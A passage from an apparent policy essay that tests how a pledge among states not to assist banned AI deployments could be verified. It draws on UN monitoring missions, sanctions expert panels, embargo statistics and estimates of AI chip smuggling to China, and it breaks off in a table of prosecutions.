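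ONUCA was much better at checking what people were willing to show. In the spring and early summer of 1990, more than 22,000 members of the contra forces demobilised, and ONUCA collected 15,144 small arms. But it could count only the weapons that fighters brought. At the main camp in Honduras, most of these weapons were obsolete or broken, and the active fighters had apparently already gone back to Nicaragua.

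By October 1991, the UN Secretary-General thought the powers behind the two sides were disengaging. Violations continued, but criminals seeking money committed more and more of them. He had no evidence of foreign help for the armed groups that had reappeared in Nicaragua, but the observers were not equipped to find secret help and could easily have missed it.

ONUCA probably had little to do with the improvement. In February 1990, Nicaraguans had voted out the government that the United States opposed, and the Cold War was ending. The five presidents knew how much depended on outsiders, and in December 1989 they had asked the Secretary-General to involve states with interests in the region more directly in the peace effort, as he recalled in a UN report published in Spanish. An AI pledge among countries that host data centres would also depend on outsiders if the government paying for the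 chips never joined.

### Afghanistan: fifty officers and thousands of complaints

The Geneva Accords of April 1988 did include the outside powers. Afghanistan and Pakistan promised not to interfere in each other's affairs, and the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its troops from Afghanistan by February 1989. The United States and the Soviet Union signed as guarantors and pledged to "invariably refrain from any form of interference and intervention" in Afghanistan or Pakistan (Dipublico, *Geneva Agreements on Afghanistan*, 1988).

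Read literally, this should have ended American arms supplies to the mujahideen, the rebels fighting the Soviet-backed government in Kabul. The Los Angeles Times (1988) noted that the accords seemed to bar all outside interference, yet before the signing the United States had sent Moscow a formal statement of its position on military aid to the rebels. The dispute was about "symmetry" between American and Soviet aid. MERIP's *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988) describes a vague understanding that American arms would keep coming until Soviet aid to Kabul stopped, but both continued.

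The UN's monitoring mission, UNGOMAP, had 50 military officers, split between Kabul and Islamabad. They verified the Soviet withdrawal, according to a second UN Peacekeeping history. Soviet officers gave them a map of the garrisons and a timetable. UNGOMAP placed teams at two border crossings and an air base, and where fighting kept it away from a garrison, it counted the troops as they left the country. About 100,300 soldiers went home. The Soviet Union had good reason to help because it wanted the world to see its troops leave.

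Arms for the rebels were a different matter. The accords let each side complain to UNGOMAP, and both did constantly. The totals below run from May 1988, when the accords took effect. They come from two 1989 United Nations documents, *Implementation of the Agreements on the Settlement of the Situation* and, for the later date, *The Situation in Afghanistan and Its Implications for International Peace and Security*.

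| Complaints up to | By Afghanistan | By Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 1989 | 2,132 | 877 |
| 30 September 1989 | 5,738 | 1,116 |

The Afghan government made about eight complaints a day before the Soviet withdrawal was complete and about sixteen a day afterwards. They covered border crossings by men and weapons, training camps and arms depots in Pakistan, rocket attacks on cities, and hostile propaganda. Pakistan complained of bombings, sabotage and missiles that landed on its territory.

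By the end of September 1989, UNGOMAP had delivered 76 reports to the two governments. Most reports dealt with several complaints, but each would have had to deal with about ninety to cover them all. Neither UN document gives the number of complaints that inspectors confirmed, so these totals don't show how often the accusations were true. Most complaints contained too little information to investigate. Others arrived late or concerned places that were hard to reach because of fighting or mountains. From April 1989, UNGOMAP kept teams at three border points on the Pakistani side, but only during the day, and it was still negotiating with Pakistan about keeping them there at night.

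In a letter circulated by the United Nations, the Afghan government claimed that the monitors' failure to investigate properly had encouraged Pakistan to interfere more, and it asked for an inquiry into an arms depot at Garm Chishma. The monitoring mission, UNGOMAP, closed in March 1990 because the signatories could not agree to extend it.

The mission still had some value. From March 1989, the two sides met ten times to discuss its reports, and the Secretary-General thought these meetings helped both them and the inspectors. But a monitor that has to accept every complaint is easily overwhelmed. An AI pledge could require an accuser to give at least a location, a date and one piece of checkable evidence, such as a payment record or a chip's serial number, so that inspectors could spend their time on credible complaints rather than propaganda.

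### Rivals who know and keep quiet

Soviet intelligence knew that the United States was arming the rebels, so the Soviet Union, like the inspectors, could have accused it. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that rivals who detect each other's covert aid sometimes stay silent on purpose. Once the aid is public, leaders come under pressure to respond, and a limited war may spread. If both sides keep up the pretence, each can hold back without looking weak. By keeping its aid secret, the supporter also signals to its rival that it wants to keep the war limited.

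Carson's clearest example is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly flew combat missions against American aircraft. American officials detected the missions and attributed them to the Soviet Union, but did not publicise them because they feared that the public would demand a wider war.

Afghanistan fits part of this theory. In an American record of talks between the American and Soviet foreign ministers, held by the National Security Archive, Secretary of State George Shultz recalled a Soviet suggestion that the United States could say it would go on supporting its friends. The Soviet Union would keep the right to complain but would not claim that anyone was violating the accords. Another American record, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation*, describes symmetry in military assistance as "the key issue" between the two sides. The National Security Archive concludes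 that Moscow eventually accepted continued American arms deliveries through Pakistan, even in violation of the accords.

The dispute over arms was largely public. The Americans wanted to state their right to send arms publicly and credibly, and Moscow could object freely as long as it did not call the deliveries a breach. Kabul openly accused both Pakistan and the United States of breaking the accords and undermining trust in international agreements, in a document that the United Nations published in French. Only Pakistan's role was delicate, because it offered the one realistic supply route and had just promised not to interfere.

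Gorbachev's motive also differed somewhat from the fear of escalation that Carson describes. According to the archive, he wanted to get out of the war and improve relations with the United States, and he hoped that working together on a political settlement would set a precedent for cooperation elsewhere. By 1990, the Soviets were losing patience, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze angrily told his American counterpart that the rebels wanted power rather than free elections. In September 1991, the two governments agreed to stop supplying arms to both sides, which they had failed to agree on in 1988.

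The accords are therefore good evidence for the simpler explanation that governments overlook known breaches when they want something else more, but weak evidence for Carson's. A fairer test of Carson's explanation would use the early 1980s, when American aid was still officially secret and a clash over Pakistan was a more serious danger.

Either explanation is a problem for a pledge that relies on its members' own intelligence services. If the United States and China each caught the other helping a banned AI deployment, they might agree privately to say nothing, and smaller members would mistake their silence for compliance. An independent investigator who publishes evidence would make that agreement harder to keep. But if Carson is right about escalation, sudden publicity could also be dangerous. It would make sense to confront the accused government privately first and publish after a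 fixed delay, giving it time to stop without publicly backing down.

### Expert panels in Libya

ONUCA and UNGOMAP needed the consent of the governments they were watching, but a UN expert panel can investigate without it. The panel is a small team of specialists that reports to the Security Council on whether states are obeying a set of sanctions. Its members interview witnesses, compare photographs and shipping or flight records, and write to governments with questions. They have no power to compel answers, search ships or open crates. They mainly produce detailed written accusations with the evidence attached.

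The Security Council imposed an arms embargo on Libya in 2011. In January 2020, twelve governments met in Berlin and promised to respect it and to stay out of the country's civil war. They included Turkey, Russia, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which had all been backing one of the sides.

Fourteen months later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) called the embargo "totally ineffective" and described violations by the states directly supporting the two sides as "extensive" and "blatant". The six experts filled more than 550 pages with photographs, diagrams and maps, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Report*. They covered October 2019 to January 2021, mostly after the promise in Berlin. The Security Council already knew about violations because the experts had been denouncing them for years, as Arab News' *Libya arms embargo ‘totally ineffective’* (2021) pointed out.

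The experts also said the deliveries were hard to stop because the supporting states controlled the whole supply chain, which complicated "detection, disruption or interdiction". A government that uses its own aircraft, crews and airfields has no shipping agent or insurer who might reveal the deliveries, but Poland used brokers in the Spanish Civil War, and they left records that eventually revealed its involvement.

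But a government that controls the whole chain can hardly blame a private smuggler if investigators photograph its military transport plane on a Libyan runway. Using brokers makes a shipment easier to notice but harder to trace to a government. The same probably applies to AI. A state that runs a banned system in its own military data centre leaves few commercial records, but anyone who finds the system there knows whose it is. A state that rents chips through a trading company leaves records with several firms, but it can deny that the company is its own.

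The panel detected a great deal, named several of the supporters and published the results, but the supporters faced almost no consequences. Some of them were important partners of the countries that could have punished them, and Russia has a veto on the Security Council.

### Rwanda and the M23 rebels

Experts on Congo have documented a similar pattern for longer. In 2012, UN experts reported that Rwanda was backing M23, a rebel movement that seized the eastern Congolese city of Goma in November of that year. Several donor governments responded by suspending aid to Rwanda. In February 2013, Congo, Rwanda, Uganda and eight other African countries signed a framework agreement promising not to support armed groups.

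Rwanda had lost money over the experts' findings, and it did not rescue the M23 rebels when they collapsed in November 2013. This is the best sign in the five cases that exposure can work. But Congolese troops and a new UN combat brigade had also attacked M23, and it is impossible to say whether the exposure or the attacks mattered more.

M23 resumed fighting in late 2021. The next summer, U.N. experts had "solid evidence" that Rwandan troops had carried out operations in eastern Congo and supported the group's advance, according to Reuters' *U.N. experts say Rwanda has intervened militarily in eastern Congo* (2022). Rwanda denied sending troops or helping the rebels.

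In early 2025, M23 captured Goma again, along with Bukavu, the other provincial capital in the area. The UN experts now made a stronger accusation against Rwanda. They found that it had exercised command and control over M23 during the advance, trained its recruits and deployed military equipment (Reuters, *Exclusive-Rwanda exercises command and control over M23 rebels, say UN experts*, 2025). They called Rwandan army operations "critical" to the conquest of new territory (quoted in TRT Afrika, 2025).

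The law treats commanding a group differently from supporting it. The Congo experts claim to have found something close to the effective control that was not proved in *Nicaragua v. United States*, but they are not a court, and Rwanda has had no trial at which to challenge their witnesses.

Uganda's role is harder to judge. The experts had confirmation that members of Uganda's intelligence services gave M23 "active support", according to Arab News. At the same time, Uganda's army was fighting alongside Congo's against a different rebel group. Ugandan leaders may have been helping both sides, or some intelligence officers may have acted on their own. Investigators monitoring an AI pledge would face the same problem if they traced a payment to one official but could not show that his government knew.

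#### The agreements of 2025

Congo and Rwanda both made new promises in Washington in June 2025 to stop supporting guerrilla forces. This applied to Congo too because its army had been using the FDLR, a Hutu rebel group, against M23 and the Rwandans. The two presidents signed a further agreement on 4 December. Congo also negotiated with M23's political alliance in Doha.

The results so far are poor. Fighting continued within days of the December ceremony, according to AFP's *UN experts accuse Rwandan army of 'summary executions' in DR Congo* (2025). The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (2026) records that M23 temporarily seized another city, Uvira, despite the agreements. The UN Group of Experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo's *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025) states that security in the two eastern provinces had deteriorated even though mediation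 was making progress.

In a 2026 report seen by the Associated Press, the experts concluded that all sides were violating the peace terms. Congo's army was still cooperating with the FDLR, and Rwanda had repeatedly sent troops. When both members break a pledge, neither has much standing to demand that the other be penalized.

The United States did impose sanctions on a Rwandan minister, James Kabarebe, in February 2025. But a penalty on one man was small compared with the political influence and access to mineral-rich land that the experts said Rwanda was gaining. The United States had also become the mediator, and harsher measures could have driven Rwanda away from the talks.

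Much of this evidence reached the public early because Reuters, AFP and the Associated Press obtained leaked copies of the experts' reports. Officials who receive a UN report in confidence can delay or soften it, but they gain less by doing so once it has leaked. A leak also lets an accused government complain that it has had no chance to reply. An AI panel could avoid both the interference and the complaint by sending its draft to the accused government and committing to a publication date.

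### North Korea after the Russian veto

Security Council sanctions forbid every UN member to trade arms with North Korea or support its nuclear and missile programmes. A panel of experts reported on violations twice a year until its mandate expired on 30 April 2024 because Russia had vetoed the renewal, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The veto ended the panel's investigation of Russia, which was by then receiving North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

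In October 2024, the United States and ten of its partners, including Japan, South Korea, Britain, France and Germany, set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, describes the team as a voluntary collective that took over the panel's monitoring function. In its first report, published by the Japanese foreign ministry, the team complained that Russia had left the world without an effective international mechanism and undermined rules that it had once upheld. The complaint is fair, but the team's members are all on one side of the dispute.

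That report appeared in May 2025 and dealt mainly with military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. North Korea had supplied at least 100 ballistic missiles, 9 million shells and rockets, and more than 11,000 troops, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*. Russia had sent fuel and weapons in return. Both governments had publicly acknowledged the troops a month earlier and presented them as heroes, so exposure could hardly embarrass either of them.

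The second report, from October 2025, is closer to hidden support for AI because it concerns remote workers who conceal who employs them. According to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*, the report found that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.65 billion between January and September 2025, including $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in a single theft. It also found that North Korea sent large numbers of computer workers abroad to earn money and launder funds. The team used information from its member states, private companies and open sources to map technical infrastructure, hiring patterns and money laundering. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) describes the result as one of the most comprehensive accounts available.

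Investigators could do this without entering North Korea because the workers had to deal with employers, exchanges and websites in other countries, and those firms kept records. An engineer running a banned AI model on rented chips would also have to deal with foreign firms that keep records.

The thefts continued after the report exposed them. The American government estimates that North Korea stole another $400 million in the three months after the report, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). In the previous nine months it had stolen about $250 million, excluding the Bybit theft. A few large thefts can change these totals a great deal, so the totals do not prove that hacking sped up, but they show no sign of deterrence either. The report may still have helped companies recognise North Korean applicants and refuse to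 hire them, which would reduce the harm without changing North Korea's intentions.

North Korea calls the team "illegal" and irrelevant to the United Nations, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*, but it rejected the old panel's findings too. The team's main disadvantage is that it has less standing than the panel had with governments that take neither side. The panel had Russian and Chinese members, and the whole Security Council had created it, so a country with no stake in the dispute could rely on its reports without joining an American coalition. The Security Council's sanctions committee still exists, but it had no chair in the summer of 2026, according to Security Council Report.

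### Access, output and acceptance

| Monitor | Access | Output | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONUCA, Central America | Patrols in all five countries | Results of each inquiry to the two governments concerned | All five governments invited it |
| UNGOMAP, Afghanistan | Offices in both capitals, border posts by day | 76 reports to the parties in 16 months | The signatories accepted it, then could not agree to extend it |
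| Libya panel | No right to search cargo | Long public reports | The supporting states ignored its findings |
| Congo experts | Field research in Congo, no power over Rwanda | Regular public reports, often leaked first | Rwanda denies the findings |
| North Korea panel | None inside North Korea | Two reports a year | Russia ended it |
| 11-state team | None inside North Korea, but members' intelligence and company data | Two reports in 2025 | Its members accept it; North Korea rejects it |

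The monitors with the best access shared most of their detailed findings only with the parties, because the parties had let them in. The expert panels could publish more freely because they had less access to lose. One body would find it hard to do both jobs, so members of an AI pledge might do better with inspectors who visit declared data centres by consent and a separate panel that reconstructs hidden support from records and witnesses elsewhere.

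A panel also needs protection from the governments it investigates. The Security Council had to renew the North Korea panel's mandate each year, and any permanent member could veto the renewal. If a panel's mandate instead continued until a majority voted to end it, an accused state would need other states' support to shut it down. States that expect to come under suspicion, possibly including the United States, will resist such a rule. If they block it, other states could form a coalition like the 11-state team, which outsiders could not abolish, although they would find its findings easier to dismiss than a panel's.

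More detection alone would have made little difference in Libya. Suppose that investigators notice 90 per cent of violations, name the supporter in 90 per cent of those, and publish everything, but that other governments punish only one offender in twenty. The chance that a supporter is punished is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.05 ≈ 4 per cent.

In the earlier model of a repeated promise, with δ = 0.9 and no false alarms, the pledge would hold only if the supporter's yearly gain was below about 36 per cent of what the pledge was worth to it. Perfect detection and attribution would raise that limit to 45 per cent. If detection and attribution stayed the same but governments punished one offender in ten, the limit would rise to 73 per cent.

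These numbers are invented, and the five cases are too few and too famous to provide real ones. Covert support for AI could also be much harder to see than a transport plane, in which case detection would be the bigger problem and should be funded first. But where monitors had already identified the supporter, as in Libya and Congo, too few governments were willing to act. Members of a pledge can partly solve this in advance by agreeing on a modest penalty that takes effect when the panel names a supporter, unless a majority votes to stop it.

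## Statistical studies of embargoes, covert aid and treaty compliance

Some researchers have collected every embargo or civil war over several decades, including the uneventful ones, because famous cases such as Libya and Congo cannot show how often governments keep a promise not to help someone. Their results are somewhat more encouraging than the individual cases, but the studies measure open behaviour much better than secret behaviour.

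### Embargoes that leak but still reduce the trade

Arms embargoes are the closest thing to a non-assistance pledge that states have made often enough for statistical study, and they have a poor reputation. According to Oxfam's *UN Arms Embargoes*, all 13 embargoes that the UN imposed within a decade were systematically violated. *UN Arms Embargoes Can Be Potent Symbol* (Parsons, 2007) cites a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) as saying that none of the 27 mandatory UN embargoes since 1990 had completely stopped weapons from reaching the target.

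By that standard, a single shipment makes an embargo a failure. Erickson (2013), in *Stopping the legal flow of weapons*, measured how much suppliers held back. She studied each pairing of 22 leading arms exporters with 189 possible customers in each year from 1981 to 2004. She compared pairs with and without an embargo, controlling for the customer's wealth, oil production and political system, and any alliance between the pair. Records of small arms, such as rifles, were too patchy to show quantities, so she noted only whether any legal transfer took place. For tanks, aircraft and other major weapons, she used SIPRI's estimates of their military value.

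Exporters sent small arms in about 33 per cent of cases without an embargo and 20 per cent of those with a partial one. After Erickson controlled for other differences between cases, an embargo lowered the chance of a transfer by 6.4 percentage points. Exports of major weapons also fell. Since no international body routinely punished exporters for violations, she concludes that governments can comply without the threat of a severe penalty. However, full embargoes clearly affected small arms transfers only from 1995, and their effect on major weapons weakened somewhat after the Cold War.

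*A quantitative analysis of arms embargoes* (Brzoska, 2009) measures success partly by changes in the flow of arms to the target. According to Erickson, Brzoska estimated that UN, EU and American embargoes reduced targets' arms imports by 39 per cent. The estimate can't show which suppliers held back, but it supports her view that embargoes are more effective than their reputation suggests.

Erickson's study covers only government-authorised exports. A government that stopped licensing sales and then secretly armed the same customer would look fully compliant. Her result is therefore better evidence about licensed chip sales under an AI pledge than about covert supply through a trading company.

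In *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*, Bove and Böhmelt (2021) looked for indirect signs of the secret arms trade. They reasoned that weapons often reach a country at war through its neighbours, and found that arms imports rise systematically in countries next to an embargoed conflict, as would be expected if exporters were sending weapons there for smugglers to carry across the border. But they had no direct evidence of smuggling, and a country next to a war may also want more weapons for itself.

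### Whether monitoring improved the results

*United Nations Arms Embargoes* (Fruchart, Holtom, Wezeman and others, 2007), a report by SIPRI and Uppsala University, comes closer to testing the value of a verification body. The researchers studied the 27 mandatory UN embargoes of 1990 to 2006 and judged, for each year, whether the target's behaviour had improved. In civil wars, for example, they looked at the level of fighting and whether the parties were carrying out peace agreements. They then compared years in which the UN had monitoring and enforcement arrangements beyond a sanctions committee, such as an expert panel, with the average for all years. They did the same for "border-crossing restraint", which was high when the target could use few of its land borders without permission from the authorities there.

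The table gives the share of years with an improvement. The counts and the rows marked "without" follow from the published percentages.

| Years | All embargoes | Without "global security" cases |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32 of 127 (25%) | 29 of 100 (29%) |
| With UN monitoring | 17 of 70 (24%) | 17 of 53 (32%) |
| Without UN monitoring | 15 of 57 (26%) | 12 of 47 (26%) |
| With high border restraint | 20 of 55 (36%) | 20 of 55 (36%) |
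| Without high border restraint | 12 of 72 (17%) | 9 of 45 (20%) |

Across all cases, improvement was no more common in monitored years than in unmonitored ones. However, the "global security" cases, which mostly concern weapons of mass destruction and terrorism, include 17 monitored years without a single improvement. Fruchart and colleagues point to Iraq, where monitoring was thorough but the target never behaved satisfactorily for a whole year. Without the global security cases, improvement was six or seven percentage points more common in monitored years. A gap of that size could easily be chance in samples this small, particularly as several years of one embargo are not independent observations.

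The gap for borders is larger, and Fruchart and colleagues consider neighbouring states very important. But they warn that causation may run the other way, because a target that has already complied has less need to smuggle weapons across borders. Targets improved in 47 per cent of the years with UN peacekeepers, again excluding the global security cases. Here too the cause is uncertain, because the UN may send peacekeepers where the parties are already willing to cooperate.

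These figures also measure what the target did, not whether its suppliers kept their word. The most telling results on suppliers are simple counts. In 9 of 21 cases where the Security Council or one of its permanent members threatened an embargo, at least one permanent member gave the target military support after the threat. Up to 2007, the Council had expressly punished only one state, Liberia, for breaking an embargo on someone else. It did so in 2001, because Liberia had armed rebels in Sierra Leone.

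The success rate of economic sanctions depends heavily on how success is defined. Erickson mentions one team that put it at 34 per cent and a critic who counted only policy changes he could attribute directly to sanctions and put it below 5 per cent.

### Governments that sign what they already meant to do

In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little of them. They called a treaty *deep* if it required states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. They argued that states are more tempted to cheat on deep treaties, which therefore need stronger enforcement. On this view, good compliance with shallow treaties is no reason to expect good compliance with a deep one.

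A pledge can appear to reduce assistance to unsanctioned AI deployments without changing any government's behaviour, if the governments that sign it already had little wish to assist. Suppose that 60 of 100 governments have little wish to assist and 5 per cent of them do so, while half of the other 40 assist. If only the 60 sign, 3 signatories and 20 non-signatories will assist. The rates are 5 and 50 per cent, so the pledge appears to cut assistance by nine-tenths.

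Political scientists had a well-known dispute over this problem in studies of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund. Members that accept Article VIII promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted the article were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the Fund encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before accepting, so those that accepted were already different. When she modelled the decision to accept together with later behaviour, most of the apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had accepted with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect.

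The two sides disagreed mainly about how to allow for intentions that no dataset records. Simmons and Hopkins's matching works if governments with similar recorded characteristics also have similar intentions. Von Stein's model can allow for hidden intentions, but only with assumptions about their distribution that nobody can check directly. I see no good reason to treat either result as final.

Erickson's embargo study has the same weakness, because governments may embargo customers they never meant to arm. She found similar results when she looked only at countries likely to be embargoed, such as those at war or with poor human rights records, so this probably doesn't fully explain her results. But for major weapons, embargoes that an exporter imposed alone had a larger effect than those it shared with others, as one would expect if some governments were mainly carrying out decisions they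 had already made.

Selection can also make a pledge look less effective than it is. If states demand pledges mainly from governments they distrust, the signatories will include the states most likely to cheat. Even if the pledge halved the assistance they gave to unsanctioned deployments, they could still give more than states that did not sign.

### Counting covert support

Uppsala University's External Support Dataset is one of the most detailed records of outside help in wars. It covers 1975 to 2017 and includes both states and armed groups as supporters. In *External support in armed conflicts*, Meier, Karlén and colleagues (2023) report a dramatic increase in the number of supporters, a larger share of help going to governments, and a shift towards direct military intervention. Some of the increase in supporters may come from the dataset listing each coalition member separately.

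The dataset covers open as well as secret help, so researchers cannot simply read off a rate of covert support. The coding rules, which Meier (2022) sets out in *UCDP External Support Dataset (ESD) Codebook*, also determine how much secret help can appear at all:

- **Confirmed support** needs a credible reference. The summary versions of the dataset count only this.
- **Alleged support** is a fallback for claims that the coders could not confirm but that were widespread and influential. They left out accusations against a rival that appeared only in state-controlled media and that no third party repeated.
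- **Unknown support** means that the coders could confirm material help but not what kind it was.
- **Support from an unknown giver** does not appear at all, and neither does support from private businesses.

If investigators could trace the rent only as far as the trading company, these rules would leave out the foreign government in the invented case. The year would then show no state support, just like a year in which nobody helped. A researcher who used the summary version would also miss every government that was widely suspected of helping but never proven to have done so.

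Using an earlier version of the data, Karlén's *Historical trends in external support in civil wars* found that other states supported at least one side in about two-thirds of civil conflicts between 1975 and 2009. He calls this a low estimate because it excludes alleged support. He also found that very few rebel groups received support after the September 2001 attacks, and suggests that helping groups that others might call terrorists had become more damaging to a state's reputation. But that risk would have given supporters more reason to hide their aid, so the data cannot show how much of the decline was restraint and how much was better concealment.

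Historians can sometimes fill such gaps once archives open. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke searched American archives for every attempt by the United States to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989. According to *Rule by Secrecy* (2026), a review of her book, she identified 70, of which 64 were covert and 6 overt. A study of only the overt attempts would have missed more than nine-tenths of the total. Any undiscovered attempts would make the covert share higher.

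The Austrian, a magazine that also reviewed the book, quotes her finding that 39 of the 64 covert attempts, or 61 per cent, failed to replace their targets. That figure is reliable only if failures and successes are equally easy to find. If historians had found 90 per cent of the failures but only 60 per cent of the successes, the true totals would be about 43 failures and 42 successes. Successes could instead be easier to find, because the fall of a government attracts more curiosity than a failed plot.

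O'Rourke also found that most of the operations did not stay secret, according to War on the Rocks (2019). This is mildly encouraging for monitors, although exposure years later is of little use against an AI deployment that has already finished its work. Her count covers one country with unusually open archives and would be hard to repeat for China or Russia.

### Forty known cases

Predictive Heuristics' *Friends and Neighbors in the Arms Trade* (2014) explains that data on the black market for weapons have a basic problem because most known cases are those where somebody made a mistake. Known cases therefore undercount the total. If investigators discover a share *d* of all cases and know of *K*, the best estimate of the true total is *K*/*d*.

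Suppose researchers know of 40 cases in which a government secretly broke a pledge that had 40 members over ten years. If each member could break it once a year, there were 400 opportunities to do so.

| Chance of discovery | Estimated total | Undiscovered | Share of opportunities with a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 10 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 20% |
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 50% |

The same 40 cases could arise whether members mostly keep a pledge or break it half the time. The chance of discovery also largely determines whether a promise is self-enforcing in the repeated game. Poor detection therefore makes cheating more tempting and the record of it less complete.

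A pledge can also change the chance that assistance is discovered. Suppose that governments assist banned deployments 100 times in the ten years before a pledge, with little effort to hide it, and investigators find 80 per cent of the cases. In the ten years after the pledge, governments assist just as often but hide it more carefully, and investigators find only 40 per cent. Known cases fall from 80 to 40, so the pledge seems to have halved assistance even though the true number of cases is unchanged. FireEye's count of Chinese intrusions raised the same doubt about whether activity had fallen or was just better hidden.

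### Estimating what nobody has found

The embargo studies make it reasonable to expect that many governments would keep a non-assistance pledge in their open, licensed trade, even without a verification body. None of these studies estimates how often governments would secretly break it. Comparing monitored and unmonitored embargoes also cannot show how much a verification body would improve compliance, because the UN did not choose at random where to send monitors.

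Two monitoring teams working separately could estimate how many breaches they had both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. Suppose one team finds 30 breaches and the other finds 20, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team has found a third of the first team's breaches. If it has also found a third of all breaches, the total is 60. The teams have found 40 different breaches between them, so 20 remain hidden. The estimate will be too low if both teams rely on the same leaks or if some breaches are invisible to both, which is quite likely with covert support.

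Members of an AI pledge could measure the chance of discovery more directly by testing their own monitors. They could set up 20 harmless front companies, have each rent chips with money from a disguised government account, and count how many the monitors trace to the government. If the monitors traced 4, the estimated chance of discovery would be 20 per cent, though with so few tests the true figure could plausibly be from about 6 to 44 per cent. Forty known breaches would then imply a total of roughly 90 to 700. More tests would narrow the range, but they would probably still overstate the chance of discovery, because a real intelligence service would hide its payments better than the testers did.

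## Forbidden chips, cloud access and model copying: the record so far

In October 2022, the United States barred companies from selling advanced AI chips to China without a licence, and its investigators have had to contend with smugglers ever since. These export controls are the closest observed case of a ban on assistance, because they forbid firms to supply something that another country needs to build and run AI. But the United States imposed them alone, and China never agreed to them. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a dealer in China who resells smuggled Nvidia chips does not break any promise or Chinese law.

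The countries on the smuggling route made no promise either. Singapore does not enforce foreign export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Its police therefore need evidence of a local offence, such as a false declaration about a purchase. The record is mostly evidence of how well one government can restrain private sellers with patchy help from others, and weaker evidence of how governments act when they have made pledges to each other.

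### How many chips got through

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of controlled chips into China in 2023, or plausibly a few thousand. By June 2025, it believed that smuggling was probably undermining the controls significantly. In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist pointed to the superior performance of American chips and to China's long record of obtaining restricted American technology, which had rarely led to penalties. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives their range for 2024 as 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips, with a median of about 140,000.

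Grunewald and Fist had no customs records, so they estimated the number of dealers in China and multiplied it by the number of chips each sold in a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, reused their inputs for 2024, which were 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. Multiplying the two low figures gives about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ones gives 1.8 million. The model draws many random combinations, so these extremes are rare, but its inputs still come from a small number of conversations. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. A New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11.

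The newest estimate, which Epoch AI published in April 2026, covers all smuggling up to the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch estimated the total from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and then allowed for undiscovered cases. The total would be about 350,000 if investigators had found 80 per cent of it, and 2.8 million if they had found 10 per cent. Epoch's central assumption is 25 per cent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. After discounts for false or exaggerated allegations, its median for the export end is 530,000. At the Chinese end, it used the dealer method and got 700,000.

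Two cases account for 89 per cent of the known total. One concerns employees of the server maker Supermicro, whose co-founder has pleaded not guilty. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies diverting any chips. Epoch accepts that Megaspeed may have diverted none. If both allegations proved false, the known total would fall to about 30,000.

Combining the two ends also makes the estimate look somewhat more certain than it is. Epoch averaged random draws from each, which narrows the range on the assumption that their errors are independent. But several cases appear at both ends, and both rely heavily on journalists. Agreement with earlier estimates is also weak confirmation, because those estimates aren't independent of Epoch's. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, built on the CNAS figure to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch took its dealer method from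 CNAS. None of the three sells chips or AI models, although CNAS depends on donors, which it lists publicly.

A pledge should probably measure chips by their total computing power rather than their number. Epoch's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds, from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, while their total computing power tripled because smugglers had moved to newer models. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

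Even so, the ban has probably made chips scarcer in China, as one would expect from the arms embargo studies. Epoch AI puts resale prices there at up to twice the manufacturer's price, and buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if the chips were easy to buy legally. The premium also gives smugglers a reason to continue.

### What prosecutors found, and when

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts eleven people whom American prosecutors have charged in four cases since November 2025. He puts the combined value at about $974 million, but this total adds the value of hardware in three cases to the money that the sellers received in the fourth. *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors brought a fifth case in August 2026, charging nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager,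 in the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports.

| Case | Alleged quantity | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100 chips exported; agents stopped 50 H200s | Charges against the company's operators |
| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million of chips, exported or attempted; 1,776 H100s believed to have arrived | Plea deal |
| Supermicro employees | $2.5 billion of servers to a middleman, $510 million of them on to China | Co-founder pleaded not guilty |
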